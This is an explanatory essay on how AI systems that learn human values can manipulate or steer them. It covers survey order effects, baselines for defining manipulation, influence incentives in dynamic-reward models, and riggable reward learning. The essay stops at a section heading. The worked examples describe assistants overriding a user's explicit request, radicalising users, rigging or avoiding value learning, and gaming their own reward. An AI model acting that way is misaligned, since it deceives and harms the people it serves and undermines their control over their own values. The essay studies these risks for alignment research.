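# Legitimate and manipulative AI influence on human values that are still being formed

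## What does it mean for a person's values to be constructed?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people value. Much of it assumes that those values already exist and that the task is to learn and serve them. If that assumption is false or only partly true, a system that helps people work out what they want also influences what they end up wanting. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about when this influence is acceptable and when it is manipulation, meaning objectionable influence that is not force. They also disagree about what makes manipulation objectionable.

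A nurse is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her mother, who lives nearby, is growing frail. She discusses the decision with an AI assistant over several evenings. If the assistant starts by asking what she wants her working life to look like in ten years, she may end the week caring mostly about the job. If it starts by asking whom she would most hate to let down, she may end the week wanting to stay, and be just as sincere. If she hadn't settled which mattered more to her before these conversations, neither one drew her away from what she really wanted. Most people would still think that some ways of influencing her are acceptable and others are not. That distinction would need a basis other than what she already valued.

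### Preferences, values and beliefs

A preference is a ranking of two options. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that this ranking can express a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better. They call the concept thin because a ranking doesn't include the reasons for it. Values, such as loyalty, honesty or health, supply those reasons. For example, a nurse might prefer staying where she lives to moving away because she is loyal to her mother or because she wants a quiet life. If her mother decides to move too, only the wish for a quiet life is still a reason to stay.

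People also want things at several levels. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These can conflict, as when someone works longer hours to support their family and sees less of them. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may change and who may change them. For example, the nurse might wish that she cared less about money and that no software had any influence on whether she does.

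A change in someone's beliefs can change what she wants without changing her values. If the assistant tells the nurse that the new job means permanent night shifts, and she no longer wants it, she has learned something about the job but may value the same things as before. The same can happen in surveys. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured it, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. The inflation questions probably led people to assume the bill was an anti-inflation measure, which could have changed their opinion of it without changing how they felt about inflation.

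### Finding values and making them

On one view, a person's values are facts about them that can be discovered. Economists' idea of revealed preference is an example, since it assumes that people have a ranking of outcomes and that their choices reveal it. People who are confused or careless can therefore be wrong about what they value.

That last claim is hard to test. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) contrasts factual questions with opinion questions. If a survey asks for someone's hourly pay, a true figure exists, and researchers can, at least in principle, get it from a source other than the respondent. No such outside source exists for an opinion. Researchers can usually only put different versions of a question to comparable groups and compare the answers. A large difference shows that the answers depend on how the question is asked, but it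 doesn't show which version came closer to the truth, or whether a true answer existed at all.

The rival view holds that asking, choosing and reflecting partly create the values they seem to reveal. Such values are called constructed. This view accepts that people already have feelings, memories, loyalties and principles, but holds that they may not have settled how these weigh against each other in a particular case. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may care deeply about both freedom and security without having settled how much of one they would give up for the other. On the constructed view, they settle this by making the decision.

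Choosing can also change what a person prefers. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who picked one of two options then rated it more highly than before and the rejected one less highly. This happened most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

### The experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a 1948 survey experiment, which Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950. Interviewers asked Americans the same two questions and varied only their order. One was whether the United States should let in communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it. The other was whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters on the same terms.

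| Order of the questions | Would admit communist reporters | Would have American reporters admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters first | 37% (36% in some accounts) | 66% |
| American reporters first | 73% | 90% |

The usual explanation, which Tourangeau and Rasinski take from the sociologists Schuman and Presser, is a norm of fairness. People who are asked about communist reporters first answer from their feelings about communism. People who have just demanded access for their own side's reporters notice that they are about to refuse it to the other side's. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller, but support for admitting communist reporters still rose from roughly half to nearly three quarters when that question came second.

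In the repeat, much of the effect seems to have come from people's own earlier answers. *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* splits the respondents by their view of communist reporters. Those willing to admit them almost all wanted American reporters admitted too, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep communist reporters out, 40% backed access for Americans when that question came first, but only 22% did when they had already said no to the communists. Many who had refused one side felt bound to refuse the other. The comparison is a little rough because, as Smith notes, the order also changed who ended up in each group.

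Question order still affected people's answers decades after the early Cold War. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports two other order experiments with 25,640 people in twelve countries. In one, people said whether businesses and labour unions should be free to give money to political campaigns. In the United States in 1947, asking about unions first had raised support for business contributions by about ten percentage points. The new surveys found rises of about four to six points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They found no reliable effect in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people rated the two groups about equally and so had no favouritism to correct out of fairness. Education made no difference to the size of the effects, which is evidence against the idea that only poorly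 informed people are so easily swayed.

Gambling experiments suggest that people's preferences can be inconsistent even when they work through a decision instead of giving a quick survey answer. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose one bet from each of several pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other offered a lower chance of a large win. Students who chose the safer bet often put the higher price on the riskier one.

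One student's answers, which survive with Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview of him, show the conflict. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise meant losing 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 and otherwise meant losing 100. The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B over A all three times he was asked. But when he bid for each bet three times, he always bid more for A, offering 500, 650 and 550 points for it and 400 each time for B.

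Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a bid by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, and that they have less reason to start there when choosing between two bets. But Slovic reported in 1986 that when experimenters pointed out the inconsistency and let people change either answer, most kept both, which is harder to explain away.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various goods, including wine, at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked for the most the students would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Yet the same students offered more for the better bottle of wine than for the ordinary one, so their offers were coherent relative to each other even though the overall level was arbitrary. Some later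 repetitions found a much weaker effect, so its size is in doubt. If the pattern is real even in part, consistent answers are poor evidence that a person had a settled value before the first question.

### How far the evidence goes

It would be easy to conclude from all this that people have no values until somebody asks. The journalist survey itself tells against that. If asking about American reporters first only ever pushed people towards admitting communist ones, then 37% would have said yes in either order and 27% would have said no in either order. That leaves 36% whose answer hung on the order, a remarkable share, but still a minority. (The true share could be larger. Smith found other surveys in which the same earlier questions pushed most people one way and those at one extreme the other, so that some of the movement cancelled out.)

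Many questions show no such sensitivity. Kalton and Schuman note that experimenters have often looked for order effects and found none, even between closely related questions. From two general searches, Smith estimates that unplanned order effects occur in about one question in every 40 to 60, though he thinks this is too low because surveys tend to keep related questions in a fixed order. Committed people are also harder to move. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that support for legal abortion rose after questions on women's rights and fell after questions on traditional values. On their account, this should happen only to people with mixed views, because firm partisans call up the same beliefs whatever came before. Kanwal and Tran report that abstract values are relatively persistent across societies and over time.

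Someone with stable values can also give different answers to the same question. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski, people answer a question by interpreting it, retrieving some relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and picking a response. Retrieval works like drawing a sample, and the sample favours what comes to mind most easily over what matters most to the person, so their answers can change from day to day.

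A defender of the discovery picture can explain each experiment. Perhaps the Americans of 1948 valued fairness all along and the less favourable order failed to remind them of it, in which case 73% is the true figure. Perhaps they were hostile to communist reporters all along and the other order shamed them into consistency, in which case it is 37%. The student's choices may express his real preference, while his bids reflect a clumsy calculation. These readings are reasonable, but the data don't favour any of them over its opposite, and choosing one requires a prior view about which conditions reveal a person's real values. The experiments make construction plausible for many questions on which people hold several relevant concerns and have never had to weigh them. They don't prove it for any single person, and they provide little evidence about convictions that someone has held and acted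 on for years.

### Asking as a way of changing the answer

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour or feedback and then acts on the result. It may watch what they do, or ask them which of two responses they like better. To get from choices to values it needs a model of how people choose. The most common one, as Tan and colleagues explain, makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility U:

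P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the choices are random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best one. The system infers U from these choices.

Suppose the system is given the journalist survey and treats the whole sample as one person who answers many times. With two options, the model makes the logarithm of the odds of "admit" equal to β times the difference in utility between admitting and refusing. An approval rate of 37% gives about −0.5, and 73% gives about +1.0. The system would infer that this person dislikes the policy or likes it a good deal, depending on which question came first. It could treat the order as a source of error and correct for it, but someone would have to specify which order was mistaken, because behaviour alone doesn't show that. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong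 and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models cannot rule out absurd readings of the same behaviour, such as that people act to frustrate their own preferences.

More importantly here, the question may also change the person. Tourangeau and Rasinski observe that some order effects are lasting changes, though survey researchers mostly treat such effects as measurement errors. For example, an earlier question may lead people to apply a norm whose relevance they had not seen. An American who had never thought of press access as a matter of reciprocity might go on thinking of it that way after the interview. In Kanwal and Tran's words, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

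A survey interviewer reads from a script and leaves, whereas an assistant can choose its next question based on the last answer, return to the subject the following evening, and act on what it has heard. Even a careful assistant cannot avoid the problem, because it has to ask its questions in some order. Kanwal and Tran even write that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral". Most of the effects could still be tiny, and how large they are for today's AI systems is an empirical question.

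"Influence" is a neutral term here, because some influence is unavoidable. An AI system influences a person's values when something it does makes a difference to what that person comes to value. A true remark, a well-timed question, flattery and a lie can all do this, and the influence need not be intended or harmful. A value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good. The nurse's assistant will influence her values under almost any description of its job, but it is hard to say which ways of doing so are legitimate when she may have no earlier verdict to check them against.

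## What standard is lost if no fact fixes a person's values?

A simple way to tell manipulation from help is to ask whether an influence leads people away from what they want. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a similar test in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Goodin asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the person being influenced. If an assistant lied to the nurse to talk her out of a job she wanted, the answer to both questions would be yes. But if she hasn't decided whether she wants the job, the second question has no clear answer.

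The difficulty can be laid out in steps:

1. An influence on a person's values is manipulative if, and only if, it moves her away from what she truly values.
2. That test needs a fact about what she values that doesn't depend on the influence.
3. On some questions there is no such fact, because she has not settled how her concerns weigh against each other.
4. So on those questions no influence can count as manipulative.
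5. But brainwashing her on such a question would be manipulative, and wrong.

The last two statements contradict each other. One could resolve this by denying that people's values are ever unsettled, or by accepting that brainwashing is fine when the victim had no firm view beforehand, which hardly anyone would do. Otherwise, the definition at the start is wrong or needs a baseline other than true values.

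Some brainwashing is easy to condemn even on that definition. If captors kept the nurse awake for a week until she no longer cared about her mother, they would have destroyed something she definitely valued. A procedure that left her love for her mother and her ambition intact, and only fixed which takes priority, would be harder to condemn. It would overturn nothing she had settled, yet it still seems wrong. Asking her afterwards whether she approved wouldn't help, because a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about it in hindsight, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

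The natural fix is to measure an influence against a different baseline set of values. The main candidates are the person's present values, the values she would have had without the AI, and the values she would reach after ideal reflection.

### Present values

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do what they were not "initially inclined to do". This can only be part of a definition, since good advice often does the same. If it were the whole test for influence on values, a teacher who got a bored pupil to love chemistry would be a manipulator, and so would a friend who talked someone out of a grudge. So would an assistant that helped the nurse care less about money at her request.

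Present values also don't settle the case that raised the problem. The nurse still cares about both her career and her mother, whichever question the assistant asks first. The order affects only which concern she ends up ranking higher, and her present values don't include a ranking.

### The values she would have had without the AI

One could define an AI's influence on a person's values as the difference between the values she forms when the AI acts and those she would have formed under a no-action policy, in which the AI does nothing. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms used this comparison to try to define corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He needed a penalty for manipulation because an AI could otherwise avoid correction by persuading people not to want to correct it.

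He couldn't find a formal way to separate manipulation from good counsel. As a stopgap, he suggested penalising both:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the no-action policy, and V is the person's values. P(V|π) gives the probability of each set of values the person might have if the AI follows π. The term sim is 1 when P(V|π) and P(V|π₀) are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Empowerment is, roughly, how much the AI increases the person's ability to shape the world through their own actions. An AI that gave someone a great deal of power but halved the similarity would lose half its score, whether it had brainwashed them or taught them something worthwhile.

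Harms acknowledged that his formula would discourage an AI from discussing even the history of philosophy if that changed what someone valued. Byrnes thought the stopgap was worse than Harms had admitted, because plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only people's basic values, not their plans. The AI could still tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem.

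Harms's distinction works less well for the pigs than for the shop, because a person who hears how pigs live may learn a fact and start to care in the same moment. The stopgap would count against telling that person, even if every word were true and they would have wanted to know.

The other problem is that nothing makes the world without the AI a good standard. Without her assistant, the nurse might have talked to a sister who thinks daughters should stay at home, or spent her evenings reading the other hospital's recruitment brochures. It is hard to see why the values she would have picked up from them are more truly hers. A critic pointed out to Harms that his AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others, since protecting them would also change what they came to value. Harms agreed and added that the AI might even end up manipulating people on behalf of whoever would have influenced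 them without it.

Harms suggested making the comparison over a very short time instead. He supposed that the machine has a tiny chance of freezing at any moment, and asked what the person would value if it froze now. This avoids the strange long-run consequences, but as Harms says, the answer is basically what the person already values, so the baseline has the same trouble with growth as present values do. Harms has since called his formalism critically flawed, and he offered the value comparison only as a placeholder.

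### The values she would reach on reflection

A standard based on ideal reflection accommodates growth better. In the version Byrnes considers, an AI counsels a person if it moves them towards what an idealised copy of them would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions, and manipulates them if it moves them away from that conclusion. The pupil's new love of chemistry is then no problem if the idealised pupil would share it.

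Philosophers had discussed similar ideas long before, as theories of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) explains that on "full information accounts", a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the ways her life could go. This better-informed self is her "Ideal Advisor". Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a broader family of views, on which something is valuable relative to a person if they would have the right attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The procedure might give them all the relevant information, acquaint them vividly with the facts, remove their biases, or have representatives of different perspectives negotiate.

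These procedures could disagree. If the nurse vividly imagines her mother alone in the evenings, she may decide to stay. A procedure for removing bias might treat the vividness of that image as a bias. Someone has to choose between the procedures, and the nurse's true values can't guide that choice if the procedure is supposed to determine what they are.

Norlin was reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, who argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Becoming fully informed would change a person so much that she might end up with different motives, and Rosati doubted that this informed version of her, acting as an advisor, would have authority over the person who had not changed. If the nurse's advisor knew from the inside what every possible career and bereavement is like, she might find a parent's last years a small matter, and it isn't obvious why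 the nurse should defer to her. A defender of the informed advisor can reply that the nurse already has ideals about what kind of person to be, and that the advice must respect them. This helps where her ideals are definite, but they may be as unsettled as the rest of her values.

Then there is the order in which the advisor learns things. If the order of two survey questions can alter an opinion, the order of a lifetime's worth of information might alter a good deal more. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives an artificial example in which experiences change how much someone cares about cats relative to dogs, and earlier experiences count for more. Let the first shift the person's position by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and 1/16. Two of the four experiences favour cats and two favour dogs. With the cat experiences first, the person ends up at

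1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = +9/16,

and with the dog experiences first, at −9/16. This person has had the same four experiences either way.

One answer is to average over all the possible orders, which here leaves the person where they began. But the average depends on how the possibilities are weighted. The same commenter imagines a single powerful experience that would move someone a full point towards cats, with no comparable experience in the other direction. If the futures with and without that experience get equal weight, the person should move half a point. Other weights give other answers, and choosing them again requires a judgement about which influences should count.

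None of this matters on questions where every sensible route leads to the same conclusion, and there may be many of those. Byrnes thinks the approach is worth considering, though he wonders whether a person with infinite time to reflect would go mad, and what share of people would arrive at true beliefs. His main objection is that he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to have such an abstract goal.

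### Why learning values is hard to separate from steering them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, drew a more general conclusion from the survey about communist reporters. If people's future values depend on accidents, such as their mood or which question came first, then an agent that can control those accidents can control the values. Designers can't simply stop the AI from learning through such accidental processes, because without some such process the values stay undetermined, and an AI tasked with maximising them has nothing definite to maximise.

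Somebody therefore has to choose how to settle them, and Armstrong argues that this choice itself depends on values. He asks whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values, and answers that it depends on whether they want it to. Counting their drunken wishes would itself be a decision, probably one they made sober. The designer of the nurse's assistant makes a similar choice when picking its first question, since even tossing a coin reflects a view about what is fair to the nurse.

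Armstrong came to doubt that designers could define manipulation separately, ban it, and then let a value learner run. A well-meaning AI explaining something important to a less knowledgeable person will simplify, leave out details, stress what helps and play down what would confuse. A clever manipulator does all of these things too. Truthfulness doesn't separate them, because the manipulator can stick to true statements and choose their order. Armstrong thought the only difference might be whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. But designers who used that test would be rewarding the AI for producing a particular state of mind, and they would need values of their own to judge which understanding was better.

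Better understanding may not be enough either, as one of Armstrong's critics showed with a gambling example. A player believes machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, but A actually pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3. Someone shows the player a long run of genuine results from B. The player correctly learns B pays about 2/3, still believes A pays 1, and switches to A. The player now has more accurate beliefs but makes a worse choice. The critic would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

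The same critic thought a definition of manipulation plausibly exists, and said Armstrong had shown only that simple attempts fail. That seems right. Armstrong allowed that extreme manipulation differs from explanation even if no boundary separates them, so designers could still ban particular practices. He also thought that an AI whose values were close to people's would have less need to manipulate them.

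### Is the everyday distinction confused?

Byrnes suggests why the definition might be so hard to find. He claims that people picture the will as a starting point with no causes behind it. When they judge that Bob has manipulated Ahmed, they trace Ahmed's action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. If Ahmed presses a button because Bob lied about what it does, the act seems to begin with Bob, whereas it would seem to begin with Ahmed if Bob had told the truth.

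Real decisions have earlier causes in both cases, including biology, circumstances and other people's remarks. The better an observer can predict Ahmed's decisions from those causes, the harder it is to find a point inside him where the decisions began. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes therefore worries that the wish not to manipulate would do little to restrain a very capable AI. People who become good at influencing others usually think of themselves as inspiring or advising them. An AI might likewise shift human norms towards its own goals one step at a time and regard each step as helpful advice. After going through the alternatives he could find, Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name" (researcher John Wentworth's term), meaning no precise definition that would be useful for alignment.

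The argument about free will is weaker than this worry, because a concept can come from a mistaken picture and still correspond to something real. Byrnes accepts this for everyday physics, where many intuitive concepts have rough equivalents in physics proper. Harms replied that engineers can already say what it means for one thing to control for another without assuming anything uncaused. Another commenter described deception in similarly plain terms, as one agent communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead another to act on false beliefs in a way that serves the first agent's preferences.

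Philosophers who don't rely on an uncaused will have also had trouble defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear cases at either end and no sharp line between them. Many useful concepts are like this, and people apply them by judgement.

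It is less clear whether judgement would be enough for an AI. A commenter suggested telling an obedient AI not to do anything to people that those people would consider manipulative, and to ask them about doubtful cases. Another replied that an AI with other goals might steer people away from asking the question that would expose it. Byrnes worries that human judgement and culture can themselves drift under the AI's influence. However, he is writing about a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain, and declines to say how far his argument applies to language models.

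### What survives

The nurse may not know whether her career or her mother matters more, but be quite sure that she doesn't want her mother left without care. If an assistant talked her into leaving her mother without care, it would have moved her away from something she truly valued, and the original test would apply. The argument against that test applies only to unsettled questions, though there may be many of them. Armstrong thinks people's core values shift less easily than their other values, but that their views on political issues that don't exist yet are even less settled than most of their present values.

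Lies about matters of fact also remain objectionable on this ground, whatever the nurse values. If the assistant tells her that the new job means permanent night shifts when it doesn't, it has given her a false belief, and anyone with access to the rota can check. A ban on lying would rule out a great deal of bad influence, but it would not cover the informant at the gambling machines or an assistant that only picks which true things to mention.

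Some people will reject the idea of constructed values and insist that the nurse has true values nobody has found yet. They escape the contradiction, but if they can't identify those values, they face much the same practical problem. Their belief gives them a reason to keep looking, and to worry that an influence has led someone into error. But the designers of the nurse's assistant need a test they can apply without knowing what those values are.

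Such a test might be based on how a change came about rather than where it led. For example, stuffing ballot boxes is cheating even though there may be no fact before the vote about who the rightful winner is. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests asking whether the result of a conversation depends on the person in it. An assistant working secretly for the other hospital would try to get every nurse to take the job, while one giving honest counsel would see different nurses reach different decisions. This test could miss some manipulation, since a manipulator could let each nurse choose between two outcomes it had picked in advance.

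## Why would an AI that learns values gain from changing them?

Suppose the nurse's AI assistant earns a point whenever she says she is satisfied with her life. It can earn more points by helping her get what she wants, but it can earn the same points by getting her to want what she already has or whatever is easiest to provide. An objective has an influence incentive if an AI can score higher on it by changing what people want. An AI that learns values may face this incentive whenever its actions can change the values its score depends on.

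*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so the assistant that scores best on this objective ignores her request and supports her bad diet. Alice ends up content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

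An AI can also exploit people without changing their values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one video a day and earns a reward only if the user watches it to the end. Each user has fixed tastes and fixed weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the recommender knew both, users finished about 77% of its videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else, at −2.4 on a scale where doing something else counts as 0. A recommender that picked whatever users would most enjoy left them at about +3, but they finished only 46% of its videos. Changing what users like would be another way to raise the completion rate, but the simulation doesn't include it.

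### A model of a person who can change

The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This changes two parts of the standard model:

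- The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ now depends on θ.
- The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so the AI's action can affect both.

The model doesn't assume that the person has true values. R_θ is whatever the best available learning method would infer about someone in cognitive state θ, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true reward function lies behind all these versions. The model therefore suits constructed values, but someone has to decide which version of the person scores each step. One natural choice is the person as they are at that step:

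U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , summed over H steps

Carroll and colleagues use the term "real-time reward" for an objective that scores each step by the values the person holds at that step and adds up the scores over a horizon, H. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time do roughly this, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

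Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. One step of conspiracy theories turns him into a believer, and one step without them turns him back. The original Bob scores a step at +10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he believes, he scores a step at −100 if the system does nothing and +100 if it shows him conspiracy theories.

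| Steps counted | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

At the first step Bob hasn't changed yet, so he hates what he sees, but he loves it from the second step on. Compared with doing nothing, the influence lowers the reward by 110 points at the first step and raises it by 90 at every later step, so the total reward is higher from the third step on. A system that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

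These numbers are invented, and the original Bob's objection should arguably weigh more. But raising it from −100 to −1,000 only delays the point at which influence increases total reward, from the third step to the thirteenth. His objection could instead grow with the horizon, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, the changed Bob's enthusiasm could then grow too, and the two would escalate without end. Real-time reward adds up the scores of different selves as if they all used the same scale, and it isn't clear that they do.

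Another of their examples is starker. A person scores the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. After being influenced, they score doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Both before and after, the person would prefer the AI to always do nothing. That earns 15 points over three steps, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence has made them easier to satisfy.

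An AI's incentive to influence someone isn't always sinister. Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's example for Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she starts exercising, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would find this influence acceptable, or at least much less troubling than Bob's, although the mathematics is identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude from the model that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find problems with all of them.

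### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues, like Harms, measure influence against the no-action policy. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would under the no-action policy.

They then prove a theorem for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, one particular action switches them permanently from the first to the second, and nothing happens at random. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person, because the reward lost by changing them is limited while the gain grows with every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings in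 one extra point per step, the AI makes up the loss after about 1,000 steps.

This theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he changes back when the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The theorem also requires that the AI get more reward from the person after the change. If conspiracy theorists were harder to please than other people, the system wouldn't have this reason to create them.

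Training systems to look only a step or two ahead rules out slow forms of influence, but not influence that raises reward immediately. A system trained over three steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten, which also means it cannot learn to teach someone an idea that takes ten steps to explain. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system with a horizon of one step always picks clickbait for a user who still trusts it, because the lower rewards come after that horizon.

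A longer horizon helps here, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they warn that this could replace one bad influence with another. Addictive habits take time to form, so a system that looks only one step ahead can't learn to encourage them, while one that looks further ahead might. They say it is still unknown whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

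Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system looks. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Its choices take later videos into account, even though it seems to look only one step ahead, because the predictions depend on what it will show later in the session. Each round of retraining updates those predictions with data from the latest version of the recommender. This cycle of choosing by the current predictions, measuring the results and updating the predictions is a basic reinforcement learning procedure. Under ideal conditions, it leads to the policy that produces the most watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues add that real recommenders are messier.

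### Rigging the learning process

So far the system has known how each version of the person would score its actions. A value learner has to find this out, and it may be able to influence what it finds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10 if that is what the child ends up wanting, while medicine brings 1.

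Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother because "banker" leads to the highest reward, and so chooses the answer while appearing to ask for advice. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does.

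Rigging can lead to choices that are worse by every standard involved. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father gives only 1. But asking her lowers the score from 10 to 9 by the standard of someone who wants to be a banker, and from 1 to 0 by the standard of someone who wants to be a doctor.

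An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated world where it could walk to a parent to ask which career to pursue, and could collect either money or a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". Until it asked, the agent gave each career half the weight, so going straight for the money had an expected reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). Asking first would have given it less than 1, so it learned to take the money without asking.

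The nurse's assistant could be in a similar position, since its opening question may determine what she cares about more. If the assistant is rewarded for her satisfaction, and she is easier to satisfy as a career woman than as a carer, it will score best by opening with the question about her career.

Making the process unriggable would stop this trick, but not every other one. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, its goal has an even chance of being "white wins", so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

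Their stronger condition is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If the child's parents are certain to agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one, then asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is still unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is right. No fact that existed before the question settles the right career in that case, so the process is influenceable.

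The nurse may be in this situation. Uninfluenceable learning requires an already fixed fact about her that the assistant's questions can uncover. If her values are constructed, there may be no such fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process gives the same results, on average, as some uninfluenceable one with a large enough set of possible environments. But the "facts" this requires can be strange. When both parents would say "banker", the construction in the proof gives the child a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. This makes the averages match, but it is hard to see it as what the child really values.

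Designers can also create a fact by decree. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If its goal is whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. If its goal is what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it again has no influence, because it learns nothing about that by writing its own note. In their experiments, a similar rule made the mother's answer the correct one, since the default policy was to go to her. The agent could no longer choose its goal because the designers had chosen it. A designer could likewise declare that the nurse's values are whatever a standard opening question brings out. The assistant could then no longer rig those values, but they would be just as arbitrary.

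### What training on simulated users produced

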